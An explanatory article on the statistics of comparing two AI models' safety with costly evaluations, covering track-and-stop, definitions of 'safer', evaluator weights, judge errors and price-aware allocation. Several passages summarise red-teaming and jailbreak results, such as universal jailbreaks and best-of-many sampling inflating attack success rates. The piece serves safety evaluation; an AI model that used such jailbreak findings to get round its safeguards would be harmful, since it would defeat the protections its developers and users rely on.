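# Choosing which costly safety evaluations to run when comparing two AI models: track-and-stop and the limits of its cost guarantee

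## Comparing two AI models when every safety test costs money

Developers and outside evaluators often test AI models for unsafe behaviour to decide whether a new model is safer than the one it replaces, or which of two candidates to release. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI called its model GPT-6 Astra "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" and compared it with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Every attempt at a test costs money for computing time or human testers. Track-and-stop is a statistical procedure for choosing which test to run after each result and stopping once the evidence for one answer is strong enough. In theory, no equally reliable procedure costs less on average if the evaluator demands very high reliability.

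Here, an *evaluation* is one type of safety test. A *run* is one paid execution of an evaluation on one model, and its result is whether the model behaved unsafely. The *failure rate* is the probability of an unsafe result.

### What a run costs

Automated prompt tests are the cheapest evaluations. A program sends the model requests, and a second program, usually another AI model, grades the replies. The price depends on how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the model reads and writes. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) quotes $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written for one expensive model, and $0.10 and $0.40 for a cheap one. A request of 200 tokens with a reply of 500 costs about four cents on the expensive model and about a fiftieth of a cent on the cheap one, before grading.

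At those prices an evaluator can afford thousands of runs and detect small differences. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the new model rewrote the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations. The rate of forbidden sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07%, an increase that OpenAI judged statistically significant. Even precise measurements do not always settle which model is safer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that, when testers reached the models directly, Fable 5.1 gave harmless replies to 94.67% of harmful requests and Claude Opus 5 to 96.34%. With the instructions that Anthropic adds in its consumer app, Fable 5.1 scored higher, at 99.53% against 98.54% for Opus 5.

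Long agentic runs cost more. In these runs, the model works by itself towards a goal, sometimes for hours, using tools such as a command line. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular let models attempt cyberattacks in test environments with unusually high token limits. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, runs of up to 50 million tokens cost around $10 on average, and the most expensive cost under $60. Irregular's average cost per run ranged from under $1 on easy tasks to nearly $100 on a few hard ones.

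Most other public prices are for tests of capability, not safety, but the costs grow in the same way. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, paid about $40,000 for 21,730 agentic runs, a little under $2 each. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median cost of roughly $800 to run one agent on eight sets of such tasks. A single pass through GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, costs from $7.80 to $2,829, depending on the model and the software around it. Hugging Face estimates that running each test eight times would raise the $40,000 bill to about $320,000.

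Human red-teaming means paying people to attack a model's safeguards or to coax harmful help out of it. The firm Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours on Fable 5.1, sent over 6,500 requests and reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reported the hours but not the fees; at an assumed $150 an hour, the work would cost $11,100, or about $1,000 per candidate. For the earlier Claude Fable 5, SC Media reported that a public bug bounty of about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours found two jailbreaks (ways round the safeguards) that worked on one task each. It found no universal jailbreak, which would work across many forbidden requests. Human judgement is also noisy. When chemists rated how much help a less restricted version of Fable 5.1 gave with weapons, two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0 on a scale of 0 to 4.

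An evaluator who bought only cheap runs would miss a lot. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the institute raised the token limit from 10 million to 50 million. OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. After repairs, the best jailbreak it had found no longer worked at all. Testers at AISI, who had a privileged view of the safeguards, nevertheless found universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours.

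Price also limits the number of informative runs. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, AISI had 15 runs for each of three older models at up to 10 million tokens, but only five at up to 100 million. GPT-5.6 Sol completed the same attack in 7 of 10 runs, and its predecessor, GPT-5.5, in 2 of 10. If both models had the same success rate, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 7% of the time, so the apparently large difference in danger could be due to chance.

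### Bandits and the search for the best arm

Statisticians call this kind of problem a multi-armed bandit, after the slot machine. Each *arm* is a source of random results with an unknown average, and the experimenter learns about an arm only by pulling it. Here, an arm is one model paired with one evaluation, and pulling it means running that evaluation once on that model.

Much of the bandit literature is about maximising reward. For example, a doctor testing two treatments on a stream of patients wants as many as possible to recover during the trial. The doctor therefore gives more patients the treatment that looks better, which slows learning about the other one. Qin and Russo (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments*, note that algorithms built to maximise reward are slow to gather the information needed for a final choice.

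Best-arm identification ignores the reward earned during sampling. In *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, Garivier and Kaufmann (2016) describe the aim as finding the arm with the highest average quickly and accurately, "regardless of the number of bad arm draws". This suits safety testing, where the best arm is the model with the lowest failure rate. An unsafe result inside a sealed test environment provides information and hurts nobody, so the evaluator has no reason to avoid testing the worse model.

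How the experimenter divides the runs can greatly affect how many are needed. Qin and Russo simulated a choice among six options whose true averages rose in equal steps. One method spread its exploratory draws evenly over all the options and needed about 13,000 draws on average. Another, with the same kind of stopping rule, concentrated on the options that still had a plausible chance of being best and needed about 4,700. With only two models and one evaluation, there are no unpromising options to neglect, so the savings have to come from stopping early when the gap is wide and from buying more of the cheaper runs.

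### A fixed budget or a fixed confidence

Suppose an evaluator compares two models on one agentic evaluation that costs $10 a run. Under a *fixed budget* of $1,000, the evaluator buys 50 runs of each model and names the one with fewer failures as safer. Under *fixed confidence*, the evaluator first chooses the largest acceptable probability of naming the wrong model, written delta (δ), and then buys runs until the evidence meets that standard. The table compares the two approaches for a delta of 5%.

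| True failure rates | Probability of a wrong answer with $1,000 | Least possible average bill with delta at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 10% | about 0.5% | about $800 |
| 30% and 20% | about 12% | about $4,000 |
| 30% and 28% | about 41% | about $110,000 |

The middle column uses the normal approximation and breaks ties with a coin toss. The last column applies a lower bound from Garivier and Kaufmann that no procedure meeting the 5% limit can beat.

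An evaluator with a fixed budget of $1,000 knows what the comparison will cost, but can't tell whether the answer will be nearly certain or little better than a guess, because nobody knows the true failure rates beforehand. Track-and-stop belongs to the fixed-confidence setting, where the evaluator chooses how reliable the answer must be without knowing what it will cost. Easy comparisons end early, but separating two nearly identical models can cost more than any safety team would pay, as the bottom row shows.

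### Variance, evidence per run and the meaning of delta

The *variance* of a yes/no result measures how much individual results scatter around their average. For a failure rate p, it equals p(1 − p). A model that fails half the time has a variance of 0.25, and one that fails 2% of the time has a variance of about 0.02, so the same number of runs gives a much smaller margin of error for the second model's failure rate.

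Variance describes one arm. To compare two explanations of the results, the theory uses the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, d(x, y). It is the average evidence that one run supplies against a supposed failure rate of y when the true rate is x. For yes/no results,

d(x, y) = x log(x/y) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/(1 − y)),

with natural logarithms. If a model really fails 30% of the time, each run supplies on average 0.028 units of evidence against a supposed rate of 20%. Evidence from independent runs adds up, so 100 runs give about 2.8 units, which means that the results are typically some 17 times as probable under the true rate as under the supposed one. Against a supposed rate of 10%, each run supplies 0.154 units, and about 18 runs do the work of 100.

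The link with variance is clearest for results that follow a bell curve, where d(x, y) is the squared difference between x and y divided by twice the variance. Halving the difference cuts the evidence from each run to a quarter. Yes/no results behave nearly the same way when the two rates are close, which is why the cost in the table rises so steeply.

Delta is an upper limit on the probability that the procedure ends by naming the wrong model, whatever the two true failure rates are, so long as they differ. A laboratory that made 100 comparisons with delta at 5% should expect no more than five wrong verdicts. The probability that one particular verdict is right also depends on what was plausible before the testing began, so it may not be 95%. Delta doesn't limit the total cost either, because the procedure will end but may take a very long time. Even a correct verdict can be of little use.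 For example, the procedure can correctly name a model that fails in 28% of runs as safer than one that fails in 30%, though few people would call either safe.

### From Chernoff to track-and-stop with prices

Researchers introduced bandit models in the 1930s with clinical trials in mind, and in 1958 Robert Bechhofer posed the problem of picking the best option. A year later the statistician Herman Chernoff published his work on the sequential design of experiments, in which the experimenter chooses each experiment based on all the results so far and also decides when to stop. He found efficient procedures for the limiting case in which an observation costs almost nothing compared with a wrong conclusion. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins worked out the corresponding limit for reward maximisation in 1985.

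For decades, the known methods for best-arm identification with fixed confidence used more runs than theory could show to be necessary. Kaufmann and colleagues closed this gap for two arms in 2014. Garivier and Kaufmann closed it for any number of arms in 2016. They proved a lower bound on the average number of runs, and the proof also gives the ideal share of runs for each arm. Those shares depend on the arms' unknown averages, so their procedure, track-and-stop, tracks the shares by estimating them from the results so far and steering the sampling towards the estimates. It occasionally forces a run on a neglected arm in case an early estimate was badly wrong. It stops testing when a likelihood ratio is large enough, a rule named after Chernoff.

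That version counts runs but not what each one costs. *Cost Aware Best Arm Identification* (Kanarios, Zhang and Ying, 2024) gives each arm a price and aims to minimise total spending. Its intended application is product development, where a firm pays for testing first and benefits from the best product afterwards, much as a developer does with a model. In an example with three arms, the original procedure gives the two leading arms 46% of the pulls each. The second of these costs a tenth as much per pull as the first, and the price-aware procedure gives it 72% of the pulls and the first 23%. Qin and Russo point to a similar model from 2006 by Hock Peng Chan and Lai, "largely overlooked in the literature", which counted an error only if the chosen arm fell short of the best by more than a set tolerance.

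### What the guarantee assumes

The promise of the lowest average cost rests on four assumptions, and the evaluations described above strain all of them.

- Each arm's failure rate stays constant from the first run to the last. During the month or more in which four outside organisations attacked GPT-5.6's safeguards, OpenAI kept repairing what they found, so early and late attempts met different systems.
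- Results are independent, so that one run carries no information about another once the evaluator knows the failure rates. A red-teamer who finds a trick that works and uses it again in the next session breaks this assumption.
- Every run has a separate price that does not depend on its result. Kanarios and colleagues let prices vary at random within fixed limits, but independently of what the run shows. An agent that completes an attack early stops spending, while one that never succeeds may use up its whole allowance.
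- Delta is very small. With constant failure rates and independent results, the limit on wrong verdicts holds at any delta, but the proof of lowest cost applies only as delta shrinks towards zero, and an evaluator who accepts a 5% risk is some way from that limit. Qin and Russo warn that asymptotic theory of this kind does not suit cases where experiments are comparatively expensive or the differences between options are nearly undetectable. In those cases, they write, it may be better to settle quickly for an option that is not the best than to pay for more testing.

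## Deciding what "safer" means and what the arms are

Before the first run, an evaluator has to choose the arms and define "safer." The choice of arms limits what the evaluator can spend money on. The definition can change which model is judged safer, even when everyone agrees on the failure rates.

### Why two models need more than two arms

The simplest design has one arm for each model, so track-and-stop can choose only which model to test next. The evaluator has to choose one evaluation in advance, or a fixed mixture such as nine automated prompts for every agentic run. Track-and-stop therefore can't choose which evaluation to run, and that choice matters most for the budget because prices differ so much between evaluations.

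If each arm is a pair of one model and one evaluation, the procedure can choose both which model to test and which evaluation to run. Two models and three evaluations make six arms. Garivier, Kaufmann and Koolen (2016) also built arms from pairs in *Maximin Action Identification*, which studies games, so each arm was one player's move and the other's reply. Cai and Kandasamy (2026) did the same in *Constrained Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility*. They had drug discovery in mind, where chemists can measure a compound's potency, toxicity and solubility in separate experiments. Earlier methods would have run every experiment each time they selected a compound, which Cai and Kandasamy consider unnecessarily expensive.

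Suppose the six arms have the following true failure rates, which the evaluator doesn't know.

| Evaluation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Automated prompts | 2% | 6% |
| Agentic runs | 10% | 20% |
| Human red-teaming | 40% | 30% |

### Four meanings of "safer"

Let aⱼ and bⱼ be the failure rates of models A and B on evaluation j, and let wⱼ be the weight of that evaluation, with the weights adding up to 1. A model's *risk score* is the weighted average of its failure rates.

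| Meaning of "A is safer" | Formula | Result for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk score | Σ wⱼaⱼ < Σ wⱼbⱼ | With equal weights, A is safer (17.3% against 18.7%) |
| Lower failure rate on every evaluation | aⱼ < bⱼ for every j | Neither model is safer |
| Lower failure rate on the worst evaluation | max aⱼ < max bⱼ | B is safer (30% against 40%) |
| Not worse by more than a margin m | Σ wⱼaⱼ < Σ wⱼbⱼ + m | With equal weights and a margin of 2 points, each model passes against the other |

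Each meaning of "safer" also calls for different testing. An *alternative world* is a set of failure rates for which the correct answer would be different, and the test results must make every such world implausible. For a given alternative world, each arm contributes its average number of runs times d(x, y), where x is the arm's true failure rate and y is its rate in that world. Under the lower bound used in the earlier table of bills, these contributions must add up to at least d(δ, 1 − δ), which is 2.65 when δ is 5%. The alternative that is hardest to exclude therefore determines how many runs the evaluator needs and on which arms.

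In a second pair of models, Model C fails in 10%, 20% and 28% of runs on three evaluations, while Model D fails in 30% on each. C is safer by any of the four definitions.

To show that C has the lower risk score, the evaluator must rule out every case in which the two scores are equal or reversed. The hardest cases to rule out differ only slightly from the truth on every arm. Every evaluation with nonzero weight therefore needs some runs, in proportions derived in the next section, but C doesn't have to be clearly safer on any single one. With equal weights, C scores 19.3% and the other model 30%, and the evaluator needs at least about 330 runs on average.

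To show that C is safer on every evaluation, the evaluator must also rule out, for each evaluation, the possibility that C only matches D on it while all the other rates stay as they are. Runs of the other two evaluations provide no evidence against that possibility, so each evaluation needs enough runs of its own. The evaluation with a 20-point gap needs about 80 runs, the one with a 10-point gap about 400, and the one with a 2-point gap about 10,900. The total is roughly 11,400 runs, and 96% of them go to the evaluation with the smallest gap.

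Refuting the same claim takes only one counterexample. In the first example, Model A isn't safer than B on every evaluation because it does worse in red-teaming. About 480 red-teaming runs can establish this, but no number of runs of the cheaper evaluations can.

Kaufmann, Koolen and Garivier (2018), in *Sequential Test for the Lowest Mean*, proved the same asymmetry for a simpler question, whether every arm in a set clears a fixed limit. If all of them do, the least number of runs is proportional to the sum of 1/d(rate, limit) over the arms. If some don't, only the worst arm's term counts. The evaluator doesn't know beforehand which case applies, and a sampling rule that suits one can be wasteful in the other. The paper's solution is Murphy sampling. At each step, this rule draws a plausible set of rates in which at least one arm misses the limit, then tests the worst arm in that set. Kaufmann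 and colleagues proved that the shares of runs approach the ideal ones in both cases.

If "safer" means safer on every evaluation, a third verdict is also possible, that neither model is safer than the other. Establishing it requires finding one evaluation on which the first model is safer and another on which the second is. *Sequential Learning of the Pareto Front for Multi-objective Bandits* (2025) adapts track-and-stop to find all the options that no other option beats in this sense. In that paper, each pull measures an option on every objective at once, but a safety evaluator pays for each evaluation separately. *Optimal Multi-Objective Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (2025) treats the problem of producing a scorecard that names the safer model on each evaluation. A scorecard requires settling every comparison, so finding a counterexample early doesn't end the testing.

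When each model is judged by its worst evaluation, the two models need different sets of runs. To show that B is safer than A in the first example, the evaluator must find one evaluation on which A fails more often than B does on any. That requires runs of A in red-teaming and of B on all three evaluations, but hardly any of A on automated prompts or agentic tasks. Garivier and colleagues measured the saving in simulations with two options and two tests of each. In safety terms, one model failed in 60% and 50% of runs on its two tests, and the other in 70% and 65%. A standard method for finding the single worst arm needed 6,257 draws on average. It spent 5,842 of them on the losing model, mostly to establish which of its two tests was worse, which doesn't affect the verdict. A method designed to find which model has the lower worst failure rate needed 801. A weakness of this definition is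 that it compares raw failure rates across different evaluations, so the hardest evaluation will usually decide the result, even if its failures are not the most harmful.

A margin suits a developer who wants to replace an old model with a more capable one and needs to show only that safety hasn't fallen much. The alternative worlds are those in which the new model is worse by m or more, so the comparison can reach a verdict even when the two models are equally safe. It usually takes fewer runs than a strict comparison of close models. Drug regulators call this approach non-inferiority. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016) advises companies on when to use it, and a draft guideline from EMA, the European medicines regulator, covers "non-inferiority of risk profiles".

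In AI regulation, a similar claim can reduce outside scrutiny. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must have independent external evaluators assess their models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the exceptions are models "already proven comparably safe" and cases where the company can't secure an evaluator after reasonable efforts. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* from artificialintelligenceact.eu describes a lighter duty to publish for models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer". A developer therefore has a reason to prefer a wide margin. Margins can also accumulate. If each of five releases may be two points worse than the last, the fifth may be ten points worse than the original. Comparing every release with one fixed model prevents this.

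An evaluator can combine the definitions, for example by requiring a lower risk score and no loss of more than two points on any evaluation. Each added requirement gives the evaluator more alternative worlds to rule out.

### Comparing weighted scores with a control

The closest existing model for the weighted risk score comes from website testing. *A/B/n Testing with Control in the Presence of Subpopulations* (Russac, Katsimerou et al., 2021) compares new versions of a web page with the current one, the control. Visitors fall into subpopulations, such as people who arrive at different times of day, and a version's quality is a weighted sum of its average results in each. In a safety comparison, the control is the current model, the new version is the proposed replacement, and each evaluation corresponds to a subpopulation.

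Russac and colleagues distinguish four modes of interaction, according to how much the experimenter can choose or see:

- *Active*: the experimenter picks both the version and the subpopulation. An evaluator who can buy any run on any model is in this position.
- *Proportional*: the subpopulation arrives by chance, and the experimenter sees it before picking the version. An example is a stream of user requests, each of which the evaluator classifies before choosing a model to answer it.
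- *Agnostic*: the experimenter picks the version first and learns the subpopulation afterwards.
- *Oblivious*: the experimenter never learns the subpopulation and sees only pooled results.

In the limit of small delta, the best active procedure never needs more runs on average than the best procedure in any other mode, because an experimenter with a free choice can always copy the proportions that chance would have imposed. The proportional mode is likewise at least as fast as the agnostic one. The oblivious mode comes last because discarding the labels can only lose information, and it works only if the weights match the natural shares of the subpopulations. The same reasoning applies to money, because an active evaluator can copy any allocation available in the other modes at the same cost.

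For two versions and results that follow a bell curve, the size of the advantage has a formula. Let cⱼ be the sum of the two models' standard deviations on evaluation j (a standard deviation is the square root of a variance), and let sⱼ be the share of runs that fall to evaluation j by chance. The average number of runs, divided by log(1/δ), approaches

active: 2(Σ wⱼcⱼ)² / gap²

proportional: 2 Σ (wⱼ²cⱼ²/sⱼ) / gap²

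Suppose two evaluations are equally noisy and each carries half the weight, but 90% of incoming requests belong to one of them. The proportional mode needs about 2.8 times as many runs, because the evaluator has to wait for the rare requests. If the shares match the weights and the noise is equal, the two formulas give the same number.

In their experiments on 3,000 randomly generated problems with two new versions and a control, track-and-stop needed an average of 14,871 observations in the active mode, 15,231 in the proportional mode and 15,444 in the agnostic mode. Dividing the observations equally took 21,586. Adapting to the results reduced the number of observations far more than choosing the subpopulation did. The active mode had a clearer advantage in an example where the weights differed from the natural shares.

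The researchers also replayed data from a real website experiment in which click rates varied with the time of day. All the track-and-stop versions reduced the estimated risk of a wrong answer to 10%. With equal division, the estimated risk was still 67% when the data ran out after 14 million observations. The active mode was unrealistic for the website because nobody can request a visitor from a particular hour, but a safety evaluator can usually request a particular test.

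### Who sets the weights, and when

Russac and colleagues assume that the experimenter knows the weights from the start. In a safety comparison, someone has to choose them. If the weights reflect how often each kind of request occurs in ordinary use, help with weapons would barely affect the score. Weighting by the harm each failure does makes rare disasters count for more, but experts may disagree about that harm by a factor of ten or more. The developer has an interest in the result, so a regulator or an outside evaluator is better placed to set the weights, or at least approve them.

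For models A and B, the choice decides the winner. If the weights are 25% for automated prompts, 25% for agentic runs and 50% for red-teaming, A's risk score is

0.25 × 2% + 0.25 × 10% + 0.5 × 40% = 23%,

and B's is 21.5%, so B is safer. Under equal weights A was safer. If the two other evaluations share the remaining weight equally, the ranking flips when red-teaming carries 7/17 of the weight, or about 41%.

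The weights also affect how many runs the comparison needs. When red-teaming has a weight of 10%, the gap between the scores is 5.3 points, and the comparison needs at least about 630 runs on average with delta at 5%. Raising the weight to one third shrinks the gap to 1.3 points and raises that minimum to about 13,600 runs.

The evaluator should publish the weights before the first run. An evaluator who sets them after seeing the results can pick a winner without making any statistical error. In the example, "A is safer under equal weights" and "B is safer when red-teaming counts for half" are both true, so a limit on wrong verdicts doesn't prevent someone from publishing only the convenient one. Track-and-stop also runs an evaluation with a small weight only a few times, so if that weight is raised later, a poorly measured failure rate may decide the comparison.

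If people can't agree on one set of weights, the evaluator can name several sets beforehand and require a model to win under all of them before calling it safer. Including every possible set is the same as requiring a lower failure rate on every evaluation, because a set can put all its weight on any single evaluation. The evaluator needs less evidence if people partly agree, for instance that red-teaming should get between 20% and 40% of the weight.

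### Whether attack success rates are comparable

All four formulas assume that the two models' failure rates measure the same thing. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that this assumption is often false for attack success rates, the share of attacks that a judge (a person or a program) counts as successful. They say a comparison is meaningful only if the underlying probabilities are of the same kind and the measured rates are valid estimates of them.

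Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of incompatible probabilities compares two attack methods. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues had reported success rates of 89% for their own method and 31% for a rival, but their method kept the most promising of 392 replies to each harmful request, while the rival had a single reply. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also sampled 50 replies to each harmful request with no special attack, at a setting that makes replies more random. They reached a success rate of 83% on Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in an earlier comparison. The best of 17 attack methods in that comparison had reached 88%, although with a different judge.

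Comparisons between models can go wrong in the same way, so the definition of an arm has to include the number of attempts in a run. It should also include the source of the attacks. If an attacker develops prompts against the old model and reuses them on the new one, the old model faces a direct attack and the new model faces a transferred attack, which usually has a harder time succeeding.

An evaluation can measure a well-defined probability badly. A widely used set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the set's ten prompts about political activities, answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A model that answers such prompts may be more helpful without being less safe.

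Errors by the judge can do more damage, because they may differ between models. If the true failure rate is p, the judge reports on average

TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p),

where TPR is the share of real failures that it catches and FPR the share of safe replies that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two models that both fail half the time, with a judge that is right about 80% of the replies from each. The reported rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%. Those figures imply that the judge catches 76% of real failures and flags 16% of safe replies from one model, against 90% and 30% from the other. Track-and-stop would treat the difference as real. It could stop after an average of about 270 runs and name one model as safer, and a smaller delta would only make the false verdict more certain.

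Real judges can disagree about which model is safer. In one published comparison, a rule-based judge put an attack's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while ChatGPT as judge put it at 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet. Using the same prompts, settings and judge for both models doesn't solve the problem, because the judge can still make different errors on each model. Some evaluators therefore qualify their results. NIST, the US standards agency, says its figures on cheating by AI agents show what its review tool detected and are not "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model". AISI tested its own cheating monitor against hand-labelled cases and calls the resulting rates lower bounds, so comparing two of them doesn't establish which model's true rate is higher.

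The best reply to the objection comes from the recommendations in the same paper. An evaluator can define in advance what counts as harm, which requests to sample and how many attempts to allow, and then check that complying with each request really would be harmful. People can grade a sample of replies from each model separately, which gives the judge's error rates for that model. The correction is then simple:

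p = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

In the example, this gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 for one model and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 for the other, or 50% for both. Comparing two models in one planned study is also easier than comparing figures from separate publications, because the evaluator controls how both models are tested. The objection rules out many comparisons of published rates, but not a careful head-to-head test. The cost of that test includes human grading, and the stopping rule has to allow for uncertainty about the judge's error rates as well as the failure rates.

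Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red-teaming that looks for new kinds of failure without trying to measure how often they occur. Finding the first universal jailbreak teaches a tester something important about a model, but it doesn't give a failure rate. The discovery can justify a separate rule that the evaluator applies before comparing risk scores, such as refusing to release any model with a known universal jailbreak.

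## Splitting the money between tests: the square-root rule

After choosing the arms and weights, the evaluator decides how many runs of each arm to buy. The cheapest reliable split gives each arm runs in proportion to its weight times its standard deviation, divided by the square root of its price. This *square-root rule* comes from a lower bound on what any reliable procedure must spend.

### The least that a reliable procedure can spend

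The bound takes three steps. From here on, c is the price of a run.

Take a procedure that names the wrong model with probability at most δ, and suppose that Model A really is safer. The procedure then names A with probability at least 1 − δ. In any alternative world where B is safer, it names A with probability at most δ. The procedure can tell the two worlds apart only by the test results, so the results must carry enough evidence to produce this change in behaviour. Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, turned this idea into a change-of-measure inequality, the source of the minimum numbers of runs given earlier. Let E[Nₐ] be the average number of runs of arm a, xₐ its true failure rate and yₐ its rate in the alternative world. Then

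Σ E[Nₐ] d(xₐ, yₐ) ≥ d(δ, 1 − δ).

The left side is still the evidence from the runs, and the right side is the least evidence that the verdict alone must provide about which world is real. The verdict summarises the results, so it can't contain more evidence than they do.

The right side equals (1 − 2δ) log((1 − δ)/δ), which is 2.65 when δ is 5%, 4.50 when it is 1% and 6.89 when it is 0.1%. It approaches log(1/δ) as δ shrinks, so many papers write the bound with log(1/δ) instead. At 5%, log(1/δ) is 3.00, which overstates the minimum by 13%.

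Prices enter in the second step. The average bill C is the sum over the arms of price times average number of runs. If a share qₐ of the bill goes to arm a, that arm gets qₐC/cₐ runs on average, and the inequality becomes

C × Σ qₐ d(xₐ, yₐ)/cₐ ≥ d(δ, 1 − δ).

A dollar spent on arm a therefore buys d(xₐ, yₐ)/cₐ units of evidence. A $100 agentic run is a better buy than a $1 prompt only if it supplies more than 100 times as much evidence against a given alternative world.

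The best buy depends on the alternative, however. If an alternative world differs from the real one only in how the models behave on agentic tasks, prompts supply no evidence against it at any price. In the third step, the evaluator therefore looks for the split whose evidence per dollar is greatest against the alternative that is hardest to exclude:

1/T\* = max over splits q of [min over alternative worlds y of Σ qₐ d(xₐ, yₐ)/cₐ],

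C ≥ T\* × d(δ, 1 − δ).

T\* is the *characteristic cost*, in dollars per unit of evidence. It depends on the failure rates, the prices and the definition of "safer," but not on delta. Reducing delta from 5% to 0.1% makes the evaluator 50 times less likely to name the wrong model but multiplies the minimum bill by only 2.6.

Kanarios and colleagues proved this bound for finding the best arm, and Garivier and Kaufmann had earlier proved the version that counts runs. In *Cost-Aware Optimal Pairwise Pure Exploration*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2025) extended it to any question that can be answered by comparing pairs of arms, such as a full ranking, and allowed some arms to be free. The three steps also work for weighted risk scores, with a different set of alternative worlds.

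### Two models and one evaluation

For two arms whose results follow bell curves with a variance of 1, Kanarios and colleagues found that the least average bill for small delta is about

2(√c₁ + √c₂)² / gap² × log(1/δ).

If both arms have a variance of σ², the bill is σ² times as large.

The square roots come from diminishing returns. The alternative world that is hardest to rule out moves both models' averages to a common value between them. With N₁ and N₂ runs, the evidence against that world is gap² divided by 2σ²(1/N₁ + 1/N₂), so the evaluator needs to make 1/N₁ + 1/N₂ small enough at the lowest cost. One more run of a model lowers its term by about 1/N² and costs c, so the reduction per dollar is about 1/(N²c). The evaluator should keep buying runs of whichever model offers the larger reduction per dollar until the two are equal, at which point N is proportional to 1/√c. If one model's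 runs cost four times as much as the other's, the evaluator should run it half as many times and spend twice as much on it.

Suppose two models fail in 60% and 40% of runs, so both have a variance of 0.24. A run costs $9 on the first model and $1 on the second. With delta at 5%, the minimum cost is about $510, which covers 42 runs of the first model and 127 of the second. Running both models equally often would take 64 runs of each and cost about $640.

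Qin and Russo derived the same rule from a different objective. Instead of fixing delta, the experimenter minimizes the cost of the tests plus the loss from every member of a large population who gets the wrong treatment. With two arms, the best allocation again makes each arm's number of runs proportional to 1/√c.

With one evaluation and equal variances, the rule never saves more than half the cost of equal runs. Per unit of evidence, equal runs cost 4σ²(c₁ + c₂)/gap², while the best split costs 2σ²(√c₁ + √c₂)²/gap², and (√c₁ + √c₂)² is never smaller than c₁ + c₂. Wu and colleagues cover the case where one model's runs are free, which helps explain the limit. The evaluator can then measure that model's failure rate almost exactly. Only the other model's results contribute to the uncertainty about the gap, so the evaluator needs half as many of them as with equal runs. Large price differences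 bring the saving close to the limit. It is about 43% for the two models priced earlier at four cents and a fiftieth of a cent per automated prompt.

When results follow a bell curve, unequal variances change the split. Kaufmann and colleagues showed that, with equal prices, each arm should get runs in proportion to its standard deviation. Giving both arms the same number of runs then costs at most twice the minimum. If the prices also differ, it can cost more than that, because the arm with the smaller standard deviation may also be the more expensive one.

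For yes/no results on a single evaluation, adjusting for the standard deviations can make the test worse. *Are adaptive allocation designs beneficial for improving power in binary response trials?* (2011) examines trials of two treatments that either succeed or fail. It concludes that equal groups are best or close to best, contrary to the common belief that splitting by standard deviation gives the most powerful test. In the hardest alternative world, both arms have the same failure rate and therefore the same variance.

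If two models fail in 10% and 2% of runs and cost the same per run, splitting the runs in proportion to standard deviation gives the first model 68% of them, but the exact bound gives it only 44%. The standard-deviation split needs about 26% more runs than the best split, while an equal split needs only about 1% more. An evaluator with one yes/no evaluation can therefore ignore the standard deviations and base the split on prices alone.

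### How prices move the shares of three arms

With three or more arms, there is generally no simple formula for the best shares, though a computer can find them quickly. Even for three bell-curve arms with equal variances and prices, Garivier and Kaufmann had to solve a fourth-degree equation. The table gives the full figures for the three-arm example from Kanarios and colleagues, in which the best arm is the one with the highest average reward. The last row converts their figures into shares of money.

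| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average price of a run | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Share of runs, ignoring prices | 46% | 46% | 8% |
| Share of runs, counting prices | 23% | 72% | 5% |
| Share of money, counting prices | 76% | 24% | under 1% |

Taking prices into account halves the best arm's share of the runs, but that arm still uses three-quarters of the money. Applying the two-arm formula to the two leading arms gives an estimated saving of about a fifth.

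The third arm's share of the runs falls even though it is by far the cheapest. It is so clearly worse than the others that a few runs are enough to rule it out. The price-aware split allows about a third more runs in total, most of them on the second arm. The third arm gets roughly the same number of runs as before, so its share of the total is smaller.

Qin and Russo found a general pattern behind such shifts. Prices directly determine only the best arm's share of the sampling. The experimenter divides the rest so that the evidence against each losing arm grows at the same rate. The table agrees with their condition for the best arm's share, since the square root of 0.72² × 0.1 + 0.05² × 0.01 is 0.23, where 0.1 and 0.01 are the losing arms' prices relative to the best arm's.

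Because computing the ideal shares after every result takes time, Kanarios and colleagues also built a simpler procedure called Chernoff Overlap. It drops arms that are clearly worse and applies the square-root rule to the rest. With yes/no results, it ran 1,000 simulated experiments in 58 seconds, compared with 1,995 seconds for the price-aware version of track-and-stop. It spent a similar amount, and sometimes less, but the proof that it is optimal covers only the case of two arms whose results follow a bell curve.

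### Several evaluations with weights

A comparison of two risk scores can involve many arms, but only the gap between the two scores has to be settled, so a simple formula is possible again. Russac and colleagues derived it for runs that all cost the same. Their paper doesn't include a version with prices, but dividing each arm's evidence by its price gives one.

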